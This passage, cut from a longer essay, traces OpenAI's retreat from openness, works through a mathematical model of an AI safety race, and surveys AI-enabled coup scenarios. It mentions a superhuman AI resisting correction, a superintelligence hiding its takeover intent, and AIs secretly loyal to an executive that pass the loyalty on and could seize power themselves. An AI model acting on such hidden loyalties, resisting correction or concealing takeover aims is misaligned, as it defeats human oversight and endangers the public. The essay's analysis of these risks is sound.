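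The other possibility was that a powerful AI would be hard to control. Google Maps had a fairly simple job and years of expert attention, yet it still occasionally sent people over cliffs. Google could correct the program, but a superhuman AI might resist correction. Tests on a much weaker version might not reveal that resistance in time.

Alexander agreed that if AI progressed slowly and was easy to control, openness could stop anyone from using sole possession of it to gain too much power. He thought this benefit was too small to justify the risk, because governments can break up monopolies and software costs almost nothing to copy. He would rather be ruled by Google's co-founder Larry Page than see humanity destroyed. But comparing the worst outcomes doesn't settle the matter without their probabilities, which he didn't estimate. A permanent dictatorship would also be a far greater loss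 than his jokes about rich people's premium software suggest.

Hibbard replied in March 2016 that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources. If only large organizations could afford the hardware, a careless developer like Dr. Amoral would also need to be rich to build one.

Alexander later came to agree with much of this. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 post on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that critics of OpenAI's original plan had assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, because they did not yet know how much would depend on training and computing power. Somebody who downloads a finished model can use it, but can't easily build a better one. He is now neutral about open-weight models. He expects their misuse to cause smaller disasters first, after which governments will act, whereas a superintelligence that wanted to take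 over would avoid giving such a warning.

One part of the 2015 argument still holds after his revision. A rival with billions of dollars of hardware could use published training methods to build a more advanced model, a case Sutskever identified at the time.

### The retreat from openness

On January 2, 2016, someone sent Alexander's essay to Musk and asked for his counter-arguments, according to emails reposted by sdan (2024). Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Sutskever replied that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware.

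Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup".

Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, but three weeks after the public launch, OpenAI's leaders had privately accepted that this policy was temporary. The emails came out in March 2024, after Musk sued OpenAI and complained that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business*, 2024). They are good evidence that Musk knew about the plan, but they don't show that anyone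 had told the public.

Money soon became another reason for change. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had originally planned to raise $100 million, but Musk suggested announcing $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. In 2017 it spent $7.9 million, a quarter of its expenses, on cloud computing, according to EncycloReader's copy of the Wikipedia article. DeepMind spent $442 million in total that year, about 14 times as much as OpenAI. By then, OpenAI's leaders had concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year.

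An email that Musk forwarded in February 2018 warned that if OpenAI could not afford to compete but kept publishing, Google could copy its advances and run them on far more hardware. OpenAI might then be strengthening the company it was supposed to counterbalance.

The OpenAI Charter of April 2018 made the change of policy public. It stated that safety and security concerns would probably reduce OpenAI's publishing, though sharing safety research would become more important. OpenAI also promised that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing and help that project. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. An early mission page (OpenAI) had already changed the aim from distributing AI to distributing its benefits, which a company can do while keeping the AI itself private.

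In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. At first it released only a version less than a tenth of that size, because it worried that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two young computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already trained and released a model of the same size using about $50,000 worth of computing.

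OpenAI became more secretive as its models improved. In 2020 it sold access to GPT-3 without releasing the weights. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, training data or methods, citing competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its work so openly.

In August 2025 OpenAI partly reversed course by releasing gpt-oss, two open-weight models that were its first open language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it trained a version of the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve, and judged that this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. OpenAI kept the training data and its best models private. In 2026 it signed a letter supporting open-weight AI, along with Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and more than a hundred other companies.

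OpenAI had also changed its structure. In March 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit's control that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not make the decision last. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

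OpenAI later considered ending the nonprofit's control of its business. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued for keeping it, because the nonprofit had an enforceable duty to put the public ahead of investors. OpenAI kept a version of that control in October 2025, when the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, had the right to appoint the directors and held about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27%.

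OpenAI's new principles, published in April 2026, no longer include the promise to stop competing. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* (2026) called this a complete reversal. The new text promises transparency about when and why the principles change, which Caput's critical blog post *Their principles* called a poor replacement.

Hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's free products, so the company has kept part of its original promise. But users can't examine or rebuild its best models, and the company can change the terms of access at any time.

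### A model of the race

The promise to stop competing was meant to prevent a race in which each laboratory neglects safety because the others might. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a simple mathematical model of such a race two years before OpenAI was founded.

In their model, *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. For example, a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.5 scores 0.2 and loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.3. The winner's AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

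A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the hostility between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own.

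If two completely hostile teams compete with μ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's, each has a 50% chance of winning. Suppose both choose a safety level of 0.6. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, and winning is worth 0.6, so it gains about 0.006. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous, but this matters to the team only in the 50% of cases in which it wins, so the expected loss is 0.005. Both teams therefore keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at a safety level of 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%.

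With five teams, each has only a 20% chance of winning. A cut of 0.01 still adds about 0.01 to that chance, but now costs only 0.002, because the team will probably lose anyway and its precautions won't matter. The teams stop cutting at 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. In general, when nobody knows anyone's capability:

*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

Hostility raises the risk because it increases the reward for beating a rival. If *e* falls to 0.5, the two teams each gain half as much from winning, and both choose complete safety. A wider range of capability lowers the risk, because a small cut in precautions is then less likely to decide who wins.

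The risks teams take depend on what they know about each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks to catch up. With two hostile teams and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages two-thirds, so its safety level averages one-third.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader has to worry about the team just behind it. Suppose that it leads by 0.1 and the teams are completely hostile. At any safety level above 0.1, the second team could overtake it by dropping its own precautions and still have some chance of success. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.1, at which point the second team could win only by building an AI that was certain to fail. The formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 1:

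| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when hostility is low. Extra teams can also reduce the risk in one case, when μ is 5, *e* is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability. The chance of disaster is then 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

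### What the result depends on

The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or *e* for real companies. The conclusion that extra teams add risk also depends on several of the model's assumptions.

One assumption of the model is that every precaution slows a team down. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *AI arms race* argued that developers need some safety for their AI to work in the real world. For example, a programming agent that deletes its customers' files won't sell. If teams could reach a safety level of 0.4 without slowing down, the five hostile teams in the first example would stop there, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 60%. Another reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model. A regulator that enforced a minimum of 0.4 would have the same effect.

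The model also assumes that the first AI determines the outcome, so the other teams' precautions don't matter. If progress is gradual, people may survive one team's mistake and learn from it, though each extra team is then another possible source of accidents. The teams in the model also know exactly how dangerous their own AI is. Real developers may be too optimistic, and would then take fewer precautions than the model predicts. The model leaves out binding agreements, though Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could escape the equilibrium by coordinating, building trust or merging.

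The basic incentive also appears outside the model. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its own safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk AI without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the decision, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even with these conditions, the policy lets one company's carelessness affect another's precautions.

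The model also gives a reason to doubt that OpenAI should have been founded. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that however dangerous DeepMind might have been by itself, a credible competitor made it more dangerous, and that publishing results would help to create further competitors. More competitors did appear, several of them started by people from OpenAI. Former employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk and Sutskever each started a company. This doesn't prove that the world would be safer if OpenAI had never existed, since Google would have faced less outside pressure and other companies might have entered the race anyway. But if Altman's concern was that one company would build advanced AI first, his solution increased the danger from competition between companies.

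### When openness helps

Bostrom, who helped design the race model, examined openness in 2017. He expected more openness to do good in the near term by letting more people use existing techniques. He worried most about the period just before the first superintelligence, when open code and science would narrow the gaps between competitors.

A team with a small lead can't pause for safety work without falling behind. Suppose a team has a working AI but needs six more months to design and test a way of controlling it. With an eight-month lead, it can do the work and still finish first. If openness has reduced the lead to two months, the team will finish four months behind a rival that skips the work. The same problem arises if safety makes the AI slower. Only a team far in front could accept an AI that ran a hundred times more slowly until it found something better.

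Bostrom also found a weakness in Altman's hope that many AIs would restrain one another. If everyone starts from the same published design, all the AIs may have the same flaw, including those meant to stop a faulty one. Even if the AIs do balance each other's power, they won't necessarily look after people, just as competition among humans did little for the other hominid species.

Openness would not necessarily keep power out of a few hands, either. If hardware limits progress, sharing the algorithms gives the advantage to whoever has the most computers, mostly existing governments and large companies. If only a final insight is missing, openness might instead let a tiny group add that insight to everyone else's work and win the race. In a closed race, the same group would have to make all the discoveries itself.

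However, Bostrom thought outsiders might be especially useful for safety. Developers find out quickly if their AI can't do something, but they can wrongly believe for a long time that it is safe. Outside researchers are less likely to share their optimism, and may care more about the public good. He therefore favored openness about safety techniques, and generally about a project's goals and how it is run. Such openness can also make rivals less hostile by assuring them that they will share in the benefits if they lose.

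He considered the strategy in Sutskever's email of starting open and closing later. The early publications will probably be common knowledge by the time anyone builds a dangerous AI, so publishing them adds little risk. But if a laboratory can stop being open at any time, outsiders can't treat its openness as a promise to share the final result. OpenAI's early publications helped other researchers but didn't entitle them to GPT-4.

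### The danger from a few builders

The race model implies that fewer teams are better, and with only one team there would be no race. But that team's leaders might have more power than anyone could safely hold. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values. People within OpenAI shared this fear. When its founders discussed a for-profit company in 2017, they rejected Musk's terms because these would have given him unilateral control (OpenAI).

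Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects that the best scientists can now work at the frontier of AI only by joining a few secretive laboratories. He thinks this makes AI less safe, because medicine and aviation improved when many talented people could find and correct errors. This is a good argument for giving outside researchers access to advanced models, but it applies less well to an error that would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to correct it.

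*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes in detail how a small group might use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. The paper starts from the fact that coups have always needed many people's help. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse to carry out orders. If AIs did most of the work of soldiers and officials, a leader might no longer need anyone's consent.

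They describe three ways this could happen. The first is open loyalty to one person, as when a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AIs that obey him instead of the law. The second is secret loyalty. A company executive could train AIs to serve him while they appear to work normally, and governments might then buy them for their armies. These AIs could pass the loyalty on to the next generation if they helped build it. The third is exclusive access. A few people inside one project might be able to direct millions of AIs that are better than any human at strategy, hacking and weapons design, before anyone outside knew such AIs existed.

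In 2015, Alexander assumed that a government would stop anyone who became powerful enough to threaten it. That assumption fails in these scenarios because the person seizing power may already lead the government, or the government's own AIs may be loyal to someone else. Neither case requires an AI that improves itself overnight, though rapid progress would make exclusive access more dangerous.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train their AIs, including those used inside the company, to refuse to help with coups. They also want independent experts to test AIs for secret loyalties, and developers to make security strong enough that employees can't tamper with a model unnoticed. They say developers should tell outsiders what their AIs can do and how the company uses its computing power, and that no single person should control the strongest abilities. They recommend that governments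 buy military AIs from more than one supplier, require these AIs to follow the law, and give legislatures and courts enough access to AI to keep up with the executive.

Some of these measures depend on the people they are meant to restrain. The head of a company can order a version of the AI without the rule against coups, unless someone else must approve the order and is willing to refuse. The rule is also hard to define. In a disputed election, two people may both claim to be the lawful president, and an AI that refuses to help with a coup would have to decide which of them was attempting one. Independent experts may miss a secret loyalty, because they can't read it from the network's weights.

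Still, the proposals reduce the conflict between preventing a race and preventing a coup. A court, a legislature and an outside auditor can all have access to a company's best AI without building a rival to it. In the race model's terms, this adds people who can object without adding another team. This access is also much narrower than what OpenAI originally promised, since nobody has to publish the weights.

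The two dangers can also occur together. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that someone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust it with a great deal of power and can't easily use people to supervise it. If the AI has goals of its own, the coup may give it a chance to take over for itself.
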